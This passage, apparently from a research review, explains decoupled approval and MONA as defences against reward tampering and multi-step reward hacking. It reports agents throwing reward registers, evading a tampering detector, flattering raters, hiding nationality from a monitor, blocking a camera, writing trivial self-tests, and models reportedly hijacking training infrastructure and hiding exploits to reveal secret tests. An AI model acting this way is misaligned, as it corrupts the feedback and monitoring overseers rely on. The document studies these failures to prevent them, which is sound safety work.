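| Action taken | Action rated | Rating if flattery raises every rating | Rating if flattery raises only ratings of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
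| Help | Help | 1 | 1 |
| Help | Flatter | 0 | 0 |
| Flatter | Help | 4 | 1 |
| Flatter | Flatter | 3 | 3 |

Coupled approval produces only the top and bottom rows, where helping scores 1 and flattering scores 3, so the assistant learns to flatter.

Decoupled approval produces all four rows. Let $p$ be the probability that the assistant flatters. If flattery raises every rating by 3, queries about helping receive an average rating of $1 + 3p$ and queries about flattering receive $3p$. Helping rates 1 higher for every value of $p$, so training gradually removes the flattery.

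If flattery raises only the ratings of flattery, queries about helping always get a rating of 1, while queries about flattering still get $3p$ on average, so training favors flattery when $p$ exceeds 1/3. If an assistant flatters 20% of the time, flattery gets an average rating of 0.6, and training makes the assistant flatter less. If it flatters half the time, the average is 1.5, and training makes it flatter more, which raises the average further. The effect of training therefore depends on how often the assistant flattered at the start.

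Uesato and colleagues call an action of this sort *self-aggrandizing*: it raises the ratings specifically of queries about that same action. Their proof does not cover such actions, and they believe that many real settings contain them. They suspect that a weaker guarantee would survive as long as the policy seldom chooses self-aggrandizing actions. The example supports this. If an honest action leads by $g$ points and flattery adds $b$ points to its own ratings, coupled training favours flattery whenever $b > g$, but decoupled training does so only when

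$$p\,b > g$$

At $p = 1\%$, the boost would have to be more than a hundred times the lead. This gives real protection to a system that starts out well behaved, but less to a chatbot that already tends to agree with its users before this training. $p$ also has to include every action that makes flattery look good, so it can be large even if each kind of flattery is rare.

Persuasion in favour of one's own conduct is almost by definition self-aggrandizing. Suppose the assistant sends Plan B and adds that a good assistant is frank about how little is available this year. If the user accepts this, they will rate discouraging remarks more highly, but not a patient search for something better. An argument that raised the ratings of all possible messages equally would not change their order, so it would not favour any particular message. Criticizing the alternatives has the same effect as praising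 one's own conduct, since it lowers their ratings.

Mood is closer to the uniform case. A user cheered by a compliment may well rate any plan more generously, and decoupling should remove most of the assistant's reward for giving the compliment. Lower standards may also act uniformly: someone convinced that the year is hopeless for holidays might give all three plans an extra point. Real influence will often mix uniform and non-uniform effects, and decoupling then cancels only the uniform part.

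Decoupled approval also does not correct for lasting changes in the user's taste. If months of compliments have taught the user to value flattery, the user will rate flattery at 3 today whichever action the assistant takes. Drawing the query separately from the action does not help, because the user's taste changed before either draw. In *REALab*'s formal model of a personal assistant (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), the true reward reflects the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation, so such a change counts as corrupted feedback. This corruption favours some actions over others, so it does not cancel out. The short horizon still ensures that training gave the assistant no credit for the later ratings that the new taste would bring, but once the taste exists, training will reward the assistant for catering to it.

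### The Q-learning version

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, in which the system usually picks the action with the highest estimated value. The system again takes one action and asks about another, but drawing the two actions independently is not enough.

Two actions illustrate the problem. One deserves an approval rating of 1. The other deserves 0 but corrupts the feedback by adding 10 to every rating given at that step. At any single step, the expected bonus is the same whichever action is queried. But the policy changes during training. When it favours the corrupting action, it takes and queries that action often, so most of the ratings recorded for that action include the bonus. When it favours the good action, it mainly queries the good action and rarely receives the bonus. Over the whole of training, the corrupting action ends up with higher ratings.

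This is *confounding*. The changing policy affects both what the system does and what it asks about, so the two are correlated over time even though they are independent at each step. A similar correlation distorted learning in the Q-learning agents that Krueger and colleagues trained with a discount of zero.

The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*, which divides the size of each update by the probability of the query, so answers about rarely queried actions produce larger updates. On average, every action's estimate then moves towards its observed ratings at the same rate, so a bonus raises all the estimates equally without changing the differences between them. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for problems small enough to store a separate estimate for each action in each situation, these differences converge to the true differences in approval.

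They ran each method 100 times on the two-action problem, starting from random estimates, and counted the runs in which the good action was ahead more than 80% of the time.

| Method | Runs in which the good action was ahead |
|---|---|
| Coupled Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without the correction | 15% |
| Decoupled Q-learning with the correction | 98% |
| Coupled policy gradient | 0% |
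| Decoupled policy gradient | 95% |

They also generated 1,000 small problems at random, each with ten situations and four actions, and made the possible corruption larger than the genuine rewards. An agent succeeded if it obtained more than 80% of the return that the approver could obtain. The decoupled policy gradient succeeded in all 1,000 problems and the coupled one in 35%. Both sets of problems satisfy the assumption of uniform shifts exactly, so these results confirm the theory but don't test whether it holds when shifts aren't uniform.

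### Apples and movable ratings

The more demanding test used REALab, a simulator that Kumar and colleagues built to study tampering. In ordinary simulators, nothing in the simulated world can interfere with the channel that delivers feedback to the agent. In REALab, all feedback passes through *registers*, which are physical objects in that world, such as the two blocks that stored the apple-collecting agent's reward. Pushing one block changed the next reading, while pushing the other shifted every reading that followed.

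In the Unlock Door task, an agent with a first-person view collects small apples worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

The researchers simulated approval instead of collecting it from people. They first trained an agent on feedback it could not tamper with, then used that agent's estimates of each action's value as the approval signal for the other agents. This signal was accurate and available for any action at any time. It also did not account for tampering, as if the supervisor had never considered the possibility. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point. All results are averages of two training runs with different random seeds.

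| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot touch | 6% | 14.8 |

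The biggest improvement came from replacing long-horizon rewards with myopic approval, before any decoupling. The short horizon explains part of this improvement, but these agents also received better feedback, because the approval signal came from an agent that had already solved the task.

Coupled agents tampered as the theory of myopic training predicts. They collected apples and did not seek out the blocks, but if their route brought them next to a register, they threw or carried it to raise the current reading, then went back to the apples. Decoupling removed most of this tampering. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than the agent with untouchable feedback. That agent's 6% tampering rate must be accidental, because it gained nothing by moving the blocks.

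Only two seeds were used, but the approval agents' tampering rates differed by less than 3% between seeds, so the falls from 26% to 12% and from 18% to 6% are probably real. The difference in return between the two policy-gradient agents, 13.7 against 13.4, could easily be due to chance. Decoupled Q-learning did worse than the theory suggests. Uesato and colleagues think the importance-sampling correction may work less well with a neural network, where changing one estimate also changes others. Without the correction, the agent tampered in 19% of episodes and its return was 10.2.

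The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. It subtracted a penalty from the reward when it flagged possible tampering and ended the episode when its estimated probability of tampering exceeded 50%. It caught every episode that contained tampering by a standard agent held out from its training. But the agent trained against it learned to evade it. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining a detector with decoupling, so that the detector discourages the tampering it detects and training does not reward the rest. A developer could also keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to release a system.

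On a simpler task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling was unnecessary. Standard reinforcement learning agents tampered in 68% of episodes, but all the approval agents, coupled or not, did so in 1–3%. The approver for this task had learned to avoid tampering, so it gave tampering actions low ratings. If tampering opportunities are easy to foresee, an evaluator who understands the danger may be enough without decoupling.

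REALab hardly tests self-aggrandizing actions. As Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can shift all later readings by a constant or change the current one, but it cannot permanently raise the feedback for particular actions only. It is mildly encouraging that the decoupled agents did well even though the physics does not perfectly match the assumption of uniform shifts. But the environment contained no evaluator that an agent could persuade to approve of throwing blocks.

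The registers are also easier to avoid than a human evaluator. An agent can finish these tasks without learning that the blocks move, and the researchers had to adjust the distance between registers and apples to make tampering likely enough to study. An assistant, by contrast, talks to its evaluator all day. To be helpful, it needs to predict how the user will react to a message, and it would need the same predictions to manipulate the user.

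### Rating actions that nobody took

Human evaluators would find decoupled approval harder to give than ordinary feedback. If the assistant sends Plan A but asks for feedback on Plan B, the user has to work out how Plan B would have gone, because only Plan A has consequences to observe. Rating after the outcome helped the shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained, but it isn't possible here unless someone simulates Plan B's outcome.

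The approval also has to be accurate, and decoupling does not help with that. Even if decoupling removed all of Plan B's flattery, raters would still mistakenly rank Plan C first. Uesato and colleagues suggest using iterated amplification and debate to help the evaluator. These scalable oversight methods would address rater error, while decoupling would address part of the agent's influence on the feedback.

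An evaluator must also decide what to assume about the system's later behaviour. The simulated approver in REALab rated each action as though the agent would act optimally afterwards, which a partly trained agent will not do. An action that works only with perfect follow-up may be a poor choice for such an agent, so the ideal approval would change as the agent improved. Uesato and colleagues doubt that people would find this a natural way to give feedback.

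The size of an action also involves a trade-off. People can judge "fetch the cup from the kitchen" far more easily than a command to one of a robot's motors. But a larger action leaves more room for tampering within a single step, which a short horizon cannot prevent. Decoupling is therefore more important for the large actions that people find easiest to judge.

The number of ratings needed is another obstacle. The REALab agents took about 100 million steps, each with simulated approval, and no human team could supply that many ratings. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned an Atari bowling game and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. In those methods, people rated the actions the agent actually took, so decoupled approval might need more feedback.

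Conversation adds a difficulty that was absent in REALab, where the query was only a number passed to a program. The user normally has to read a message to rate it, so a flattering draft flatters the user even if the assistant never sends it. The draft then raises its own rating whenever the user is asked about it, whatever action the assistant takes. In the example above, flattery would score 3 and be the best choice at any value of $p$. A different rater would be protected from the effects of earlier messages, but the draft itself could still persuade them. The user could instead rate a neutral description, as with the hypothetical overseer of an approval-directed agent, but someone would have to write descriptions that mention the flattery without reproducing it.

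### Language models

A search of work published since 2020 found no test of decoupled approval on a language model. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) tested a conceptually related scheme and found that reward hacking returned when a frozen model finished the task and the result served as approval.

The closest experiment is in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), which studied models that grade their own work. Africa and Ting trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model answered and then graded its answer, and the grade became its reward. In another, the model graded its answer in the same way, but the reward depended only on an external measure of accuracy. Both conditions include the same self-evaluation,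 so any difference between them must come from the grade's control over the reward.

When Llama's grades set its reward on the summarizing task, the reward rose to about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. A model trained on the external measure alone reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when training ignored the grade. On arithmetic and film reviews, where right and wrong are clear, inflation was close to zero or negative when training ignored the grade. Separating the grade from the reward removed the extra inflation the incentive had caused, but the models remained overconfident about summaries.

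Africa and Ting's separation replaced a source of feedback that the model controlled with one it could not tamper with, whereas decoupled approval is meant for cases where no tamper-proof source exists. Africa and Ting also rewarded the answer that the model had actually given, with no separately drawn query. A fixed formula did the external scoring, so the model had no evaluator to persuade.

Africa and Ting also warn that separating grades from reward may not be enough for more capable models. Such a model might inflate its grades because it understands that people use them to decide whether to deploy it or which data to use for further training. Their small models showed no sign of this, but the experiment was not designed to detect it.

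## Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval

Like decoupled approval, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA) uses a one-step horizon and ratings that reflect an action's expected later effects. It drops the separate query, so the overseer (the person or model that gives the approval) rates the action the agent takes. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed the method for agents that perform multi-step tasks.

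MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy with at least two steps that work only in combination. For example, pushing a box in front of a camera earns nothing by itself, but it may let the agent score twice later while the camera is blocked. Flattery that raises the rating of the message containing it needs only one step, so MONA does not prevent it.

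### A forecast in place of future rewards

Let $s$ be the current situation, $a$ an action and $s'$ the situation that follows. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) and MONA favour these actions:

$$\text{Ordinary RL:}\quad \arg\max_a \big(\, r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[v(s')] \,\big)$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \arg\max_a \big(\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big)$$

In the first line, $r$ is the immediate reward and $v(s')$ is the sum of all later rewards, possibly discounted. The algorithm learns $v$ from the results of the agent's actions, so it can discover that an odd-looking action leads to high reward 20 steps later, even if nobody understands why.

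In the second line, $r^I$ is again the immediate reward, but the overseer's approval $r^A$ replaces $v$. This approval is a forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. Training therefore reinforces the early steps of a long plan only if they are immediately useful or the overseer understands how they would help.

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward for passing those tests. The overseer rates thorough tests 0.8 and trivial ones 0.7. Trivial tests are easier to pass, so in the second step the agent earns 1.0 if it wrote trivial tests but only 0.5 if it wrote thorough ones.

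| Tests | Rating now | Reward later | Total under ordinary RL | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | **0.8** |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 1.0 | **1.7** | 0.7 |

Ordinary RL teaches the agent to write trivial tests, and MONA teaches it to write thorough ones, although both use the same ratings. Ordinary RL would still favor trivial tests if it discounted the future slightly. With a discount factor $\gamma$, trivial tests have the higher return whenever $0.7 + \gamma > 0.8 + 0.5\gamma$, or $\gamma > 0.2$.

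The overseer in this example preferred the thorough tests by only 0.1, which was enough even though it had not detected a reward hack. But that lead is also the only protection. If the agent persuades the overseer to rate trivial tests 0.9, MONA will also train the agent to write trivial tests and to repeat whatever it said to justify them.

### The incentives that go and the one that stays

Farquhar and colleagues make this argument precise with a causal influence diagram, a chart whose arrows show what affects what. An agent has a *control incentive* over some quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. The test for this, from an existing theorem, is whether a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the quantity, to a reward that counts towards the agent's objective.

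Let $s_i$ be the state that action $a_i$ brings about. Under ordinary RL, all later rewards count when training evaluates $a_i$, and a path leads to every one of them:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

The agent therefore has an incentive to control every state and reward from step $i$ to the end of the task. Under MONA, only two rewards count when training evaluates $a_i$, and the paths to them are short:

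$$a_i \to s_i \to r^I_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i \to s_i \to r^A_i$$

The action still affects later states and rewards, but these don't affect the reward the agent is trained to maximize for that action. According to Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper, the agent has a control incentive over $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, but not over any later state or reward.

Since the current approval $r^A_i$ is on that list, an agent can still gain by convincing a human overseer that its action will turn out well, but it no longer gains by making the overseer easier to please later.

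The theorem concerns incentives and does not guarantee behaviour. In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways a MONA agent might still carry out a multi-step hack. Each step might happen to look best to the overseer, or the agent might have acquired goals of its own during training and take a single step that commits its future self to them. MONA's rewards do not encourage this second behaviour, but nothing reliably prevents it.

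### Letting the agent write its own tests

The first of three experiments closely resembles the worked example. It models situations where people cannot fully check an agent's work and rely on the agent for part of the evaluation. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model already good at short programming problems, so the researchers instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

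For each problem the agent wrote ten tests, and a fixed copy of the same model rated whether each test was valid and correct. The copy was not told to judge whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a penalty for length. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same feedback and differed only in whether the program's reward also counted towards the tests.

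After about 500 training steps, the ordinary RL agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it checked only that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came back in that order, and its program returned whatever list it received. Later it settled on programs that always return the same value. Its programs earned high rewards but did badly on good tests that the researchers had kept out of training. On average over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less reward but wrote much better programs.

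Early signs of the problem appeared between steps 300 and 400. Both agents were getting better at programming, but the ordinary RL agent was writing narrower tests. In a problem about capitalizing words, for instance, its tests contained only single words, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences.

It is less obvious why the MONA agent did not write trivial tests as well, since a trivial test can be correct. Filan (2025) raised this in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. If the rating depended on correctness alone, trivial and thorough tests would score the same, and training would push the agent towards neither. Which kind it wrote would then depend on its initial habits, and trivial tests are the easiest to write. Lindner's explanation is that the rating model probably rated more comprehensive tests slightly higher, although nobody had asked it to consider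 comprehensiveness. The team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

Lindner thinks this makes the experiment more realistic, because a human overseer who could not judge the tests properly would still find ten identical ones strange. That is reasonable, but it means MONA's success here depended on an overseer who mildly preferred the honest first step. The same preference did not stop the hack under ordinary RL, so the short horizon was also necessary.

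The MONA agent could also hack in the second step by writing a program with a special case for each test instead of solving the problem. Agents sometimes did this, and the length penalty was there to discourage it.

### Loans and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, a language model summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers did not want the model to use the applicant's nationality, so a monitor penalized summaries that mentioned it. The model passed on the nationality without the monitor noticing when trained with ordinary RL, but not when trained with MONA.

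The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a small grid in which an agent can push two boxes towards a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box that falls in and loses 0.01 points per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box per episode. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, then push both boxes into the hole.

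To simulate approval, the researchers trained a separate policy on the intended reward, which penalized pushing in a second box. An action's approval was the reward this policy could expect to earn afterwards. The policy would never exploit a blocked camera, so blocking it earned no extra approval. Agents with a one-step horizon learned to push in a single box. As the researchers lengthened the horizon towards the full 50 steps, agents began to block the camera, first in positions where the hack took the fewest steps.

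A real overseer would make mistakes, so the researchers also added random noise to the approval. With very noisy approval, the one-step agent often failed at the task, but a somewhat longer horizon let it overcome the overseer's errors. Lindner recalled that horizons of about five to fifteen steps still gave the intended behaviour. This range narrows as approval gets worse, because the agent must look further ahead to do the task, but the hack still takes the same number of steps.

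Random noise is a lenient test of overseers because people's mistakes follow patterns. A tendency to approve of the first steps of a hack would do far more damage than random errors. Lindner agrees that systematic bias could be a bigger problem but doubts that this particular bias is common.

Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but they hacked less than agents with very noisy approval. So in this environment, the short horizon prevented the hack, and approval mainly made the agent competent.

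A myopic agent might fail to learn the hack only because it seldom tries it. To test this, the researchers began training with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained this behaviour out in about as many steps as it needed to teach the task from scratch. The method therefore changes what training reinforces as well as what the agent tries.

A further experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary RL to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of colluding but settled on bidding honestly up to their limits, as they did under MONA, so there was no lasting hack for MONA to prevent.

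The researchers designed all these environments to contain a hack that was easy to observe. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations but did not achieve them, partly because multi-step RL on language models was difficult at the time. The experiments show that MONA can prevent multi-step hacking, but they provide little evidence of how well it would work in an ordinary product.

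### Approval that depends on outcomes

One way to make approval more accurate is to let someone finish the task and see the outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen model, which training never changed, made the decision, and the reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. Although the agent still had a horizon of one step, it quickly learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality without detecting that it was doing so.

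The agent had no reason to cooperate with its future self, because its later rewards did not count. But it could gain by steering the frozen model, whose decision now determined the summary's approval. In the diagram, this kind of approval adds an arrow from a later event back to $r^A_i$. This creates a path from the agent's action, through that later event, to a reward that counts, which MONA was meant to avoid.

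In the worked example, if a frozen programmer earned 0.5 after thorough tests and 1.0 after trivial ones, and the overseer added those amounts to the ratings, the totals would again be 1.3 and 1.7. Approval given in hindsight can bring back multi-step hacking for the same reason.

Farquhar and colleagues arrange the ways of constructing approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer arrives at approval | Main consequence |
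|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and asks whether the action helps | Very safe, but restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Still quite safe, and allows plans the overseer can judge but could not execute |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that a hack produces it |
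| Finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Removes only hacks that rely on things the simulator leaves out |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality, and repeats RL's calculations | Equivalent to ordinary RL |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main language-model experiments. The frozen model illustrates the danger in the fourth option. They support the ordering mostly with argument and leave it to others to test the whole range in a realistic setting.

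The third option is the hardest to judge because it looks like a plain improvement in forecasting. In the interview, Filan and Lindner worked out that a better forecast does harm when it lets the overseer foresee an action's high reward but not the hack behind it. An overseer who cannot foresee the reward will not approve the action because of it, and one who foresees both the reward and the hack will disapprove.

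Filan's example is an agent that sets up a company or launches another program with a sensible-looking specification. The overseer can predict that the new system will probably meet its target, but not how. Lindner replied that this amounts to bringing the outcome reward forward into approval, and that designers have to avoid it, though he had no general way to do so. He expects it to be rare when people evaluate an action by thinking it through, and more likely when they use prediction markets. That may be too optimistic for agents that routinely delegate work to other programs, because their overseers would often know the goal better than the method.

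Giving the overseer a little information about outcomes may still be worth the risk. In comments on Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, considered a computer-operating agent that clicks "Menu" when it should be booking a table. An inattentive overseer might approve the click, but if they see the resulting page, they can approve of going back and clicking "Book". Shah would let the overseer see this immediate result, since doing so seems safe and prevents many silly errors.

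### An overseer that has to learn

In Camera Dropbox, approval came from a policy that already knew the right behaviour, which no real overseer could provide. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced this policy with two simple classifiers trained on recorded behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action would lead to the intended result, and the other estimated the probability that it would lead to the hack. Approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

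Heath compared the best learned overseer with data that the original researchers had released:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (released data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the original team reported, but they come from the team's own runs, so they are not an independent replication. The third row is hard to interpret because the agent never hacked but also seldom completed the task, and an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, versus about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might make the agent competent or bring the hacking back.

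The learned overseer also had the advantage of being trained to recognize the hack from labeled examples. MONA's main attraction is that it can prevent hacks the overseer does not recognize, so a more demanding test would use an overseer that had learned only what useful progress looks like.

Heath's work appears to be the only direct experimental follow-up to MONA from 2026. Shah had already written that the core team had moved on to other projects. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that their group at Google DeepMind now focuses more on getting its work into production.

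### Ordinary RLHF and ratings for each step

MONA resembles ordinary RLHF, which also scores one reply at a time and which Lindner described as "kind of MONA already". Researchers can therefore learn about MONA's weaknesses from RLHF, especially from its systematic biases. MONA differs from ordinary RL when a model acts for longer. Under ordinary RL, an agent might work on a research problem for a day and then be rewarded for the result, while under MONA it might work for an hour and be rewarded based on whether its approach looks promising.

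MONA also allows settings between these extremes. With *M-step myopia*, an action gets credit for a fixed number of later rewards and then for the overseer's approval of the position the agent has reached. Unlike a discount factor, it gives nearby rewards considerable weight and ignores everything beyond the cut-off. Its effects are harder to predict than those of a single step, because future rewards within the window still affect how the agent learns to act.

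Developers often call the rating of individual steps process supervision, and some once used the term for exactly what MONA does. Today the term usually means rating each step and then optimizing the sum of the ratings. The ordinary RL agents in the tests and loan experiments still hacked even though their first steps were rated too. Shah emphasizes that MONA is distinctive because it doesn't use later rewards to reinforce earlier steps.

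Current agent training mostly moves in the other direction. *The Horizon Gap* explains that a single reward at the end of a task gives less guidance per step as tasks get longer. Developers therefore look for ways to rate every step without paying people to do it. One way is to derive the ratings from the outcome itself, which Farquhar and colleagues rule out for MONA.

*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a typical combination. A model rates each step after seeing what happened next, and the reward for the step is

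$$o + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} r_i$$

where $o$ is the final outcome reward and the $r_i$ are $m$ separate ratings of that step. This can make training on long tasks more effective. But a hack that raises $o$ also raises the reward for every step that led to it, including steps that looked pointless when the agent took them.

Step ratings also have weaknesses. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports on a video-editing agent. When the ratings for individual steps had a fixed weight in training, they kept rising after the 30th update while the quality of the final result fell. The likely reason is that the ratings encouraged good habits, such as visual inspection and reflection, and the agent overdid them until it used up the interactions it needed to finish.

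The researchers' solution was to reduce the weight of the step ratings to zero between updates 20 and 30 and rely on the outcome from then on. The agent averaged 0.568 across three types of task, compared with 0.559 when trained on outcomes alone. MONA would instead keep relying on step ratings. The better choice depends on which signal a developer trusts more. A measure of the finished video may be good enough for editing, but step ratings look safer for tasks where the agent can manipulate the outcome measure.

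### How long a step should be

MONA prevents hacks that span several steps, so its protection depends on what counts as a step. A step might be a turn of dialogue, a request to a website or an hour of independent work. Larger steps give the agent more room both to find good strategies and to hack within a single step.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step safely shorter than the time the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. That time could be long for a weak agent but might be very short for one far more capable than people, and nobody knows the limit in advance. Lindner suggests finding it by studying how an agent might cause harm over different periods and measuring how reliably overseers judge its behavior over those periods.

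In a modified version of Camera Dropbox, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the optimization horizon could be before hacking appeared. The researchers could see this because they knew the hack, but a developer who does not know it has to guess how many steps it takes and set the horizon some margin below that guess.

Looking further ahead can lower an agent's own total reward. Suppose one path yields rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another yields −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead picks the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, picks the second path and ends up with −91. Because of examples like this, the team could not prove that a shorter horizon always trades performance for safety, although they expect this to hold in most realistic cases.

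Farquhar and colleagues want designers to combine MONA with scalable oversight. MONA reduces the hard problem of multi-step hacking to single-step hacking, which better oversight is meant to handle. Oversight that can judge larger steps accurately would also let developers use them, which should recover some of the lost performance.

The claim that single-step hacks are easier to handle is plausible but not proven. An agent has fewer ways to mislead an overseer in one step than in ten, and less opportunity to lead them into situations they no longer understand. But an overseer also has less context for judging a small action, and a very long task contains a great many small actions.

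One comment on the team's blog post describes how debate and MONA could be combined for a model that reasons at length. A person sees part of the reasoning and two possible next steps, and AI debaters argue about which is better. The person should prefer several steps that make sense over one leap they cannot follow, even if the leap is correct. A judge model learns to imitate these choices and supplies the approval for MONA. This should work only as long as the debaters cannot mislead the person, and experiments with debate training have already cast doubt on that assumption.

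### What MONA gives up

Like an approval-directed agent, a MONA agent cannot learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which surprised expert players but turned out to be excellent. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so an incomprehensible strategy that wins is a good strategy. When the reward is imperfect, an incomprehensible strategy that scores well might be good, or it might be exploiting a mistake in the reward that nobody has noticed.

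The agent can do more than imitate its overseer. If approval equals the reward that an expert could expect after each action, an agent that maximizes MONA's objective perfectly will get at least as much reward as the expert, because it picks the best available action at every step and the expert may not. Lindner compares this to research proposals, where he often recognizes a student's idea as excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself.

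Filan, who knows Go well, thinks that even Move 37 is a less damaging example than it appears. Lee did not dismiss the move when he saw it, and commentators began to understand it fairly quickly. Some opening moves that Go programs introduced are harder to appreciate, but playing them forward about ten moves often reveals their point. A patient overseer with some help might have approved of many of them.

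Filan proposed measuring the loss directly by training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as approval, and seeing how far the program surpassed the amateur. Existing open-source programs could serve as both the learner and the overseer. Lindner thought this was a good idea.

The published experiments cannot settle whether MONA generally performs better than ordinary RL. In the programming experiment, the researchers deliberately chose a reward that was easy to hack, and the MONA agent earned less of it than the ordinary RL agent but wrote better programs. Where the reward is accurate, ordinary RL should do at least as well as MONA, and possibly much better. Approval is also expensive to collect, and Lindner suspects that it costs more than myopic training saves in computing.

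### Whether current systems need it

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They judged that developers could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward, and they recommended more monitoring first. They argued for MONA with future systems in mind, because an agent trained by ordinary RL to avoid triggering a monitor may learn to hide the behaviour instead of giving it up, and developers will catch less of it as agents improve. Google DeepMind (2025) presented MONA as a way to keep an AI system's long-term plans understandable to people.

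Part of that assessment is now out of date. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) finds that hacks have become more elaborate and that the field has no solution that will hold up as capabilities grow rapidly. In one case, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

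In another case, the evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. Such a submission helps only because a later one can use what it revealed. If this happened during ordinary RL, the later success would reinforce the early exploit. Under MONA, the exploit would have to win approval when the agent submitted it, and an overseer who read the code would probably find it strange.

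MONA would not prevent other common hacks, such as writing a program that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers, which takes a single step if one submission counts as a step. Rogero reports that making tests harder to exploit generally reduces hacking, and this approach can address both kinds of hack. Nobody has published a comparison of the two approaches on a frontier model, so the practical case for MONA still rests on small experiments and the argument about incentives.

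## Judging by the preferences users had before the interaction

Under MONA, an assistant gets no reward for making its user easier to please later. But if the user's preferences do change, the new ones determine the ratings from then on. In another scheme, the designers record or estimate what the user wanted before the system could affect them, and score the whole interaction by those preferences. Alice's original wish to eat better would then determine the score of every later meal. Soothing her worries might still make her content with fast food, but training would not directly reward that contentment.

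### Three ways to score the same days

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues compare this scheme with two rivals. Let $\theta_t$ be the user's cognitive state at step $t$ of an interaction lasting $H$ steps, and $\theta_{\text{start}}$ the state before the first step. In slightly simplified notation, $R_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ is the score that a user in state $\theta$ would give action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The three objectives are

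$$\text{Real-time reward:}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t,a_t)$$

$$\text{Final reward:}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t,a_t)$$

$$\text{Initial reward:}\quad \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_{\text{start}}}(s_t,a_t)$$

Real-time reward scores each step by the user's preferences at that step. Final reward scores the whole interaction by the user's preferences at the end, and initial reward scores it by their preferences at the start.

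The difference is easy to see with Bob, who rates conspiracy material at −100 until the first exposure converts him, and at 100 afterwards. He rates a day without it at 10 before converting and at −100 afterwards. Over three days, the totals are:

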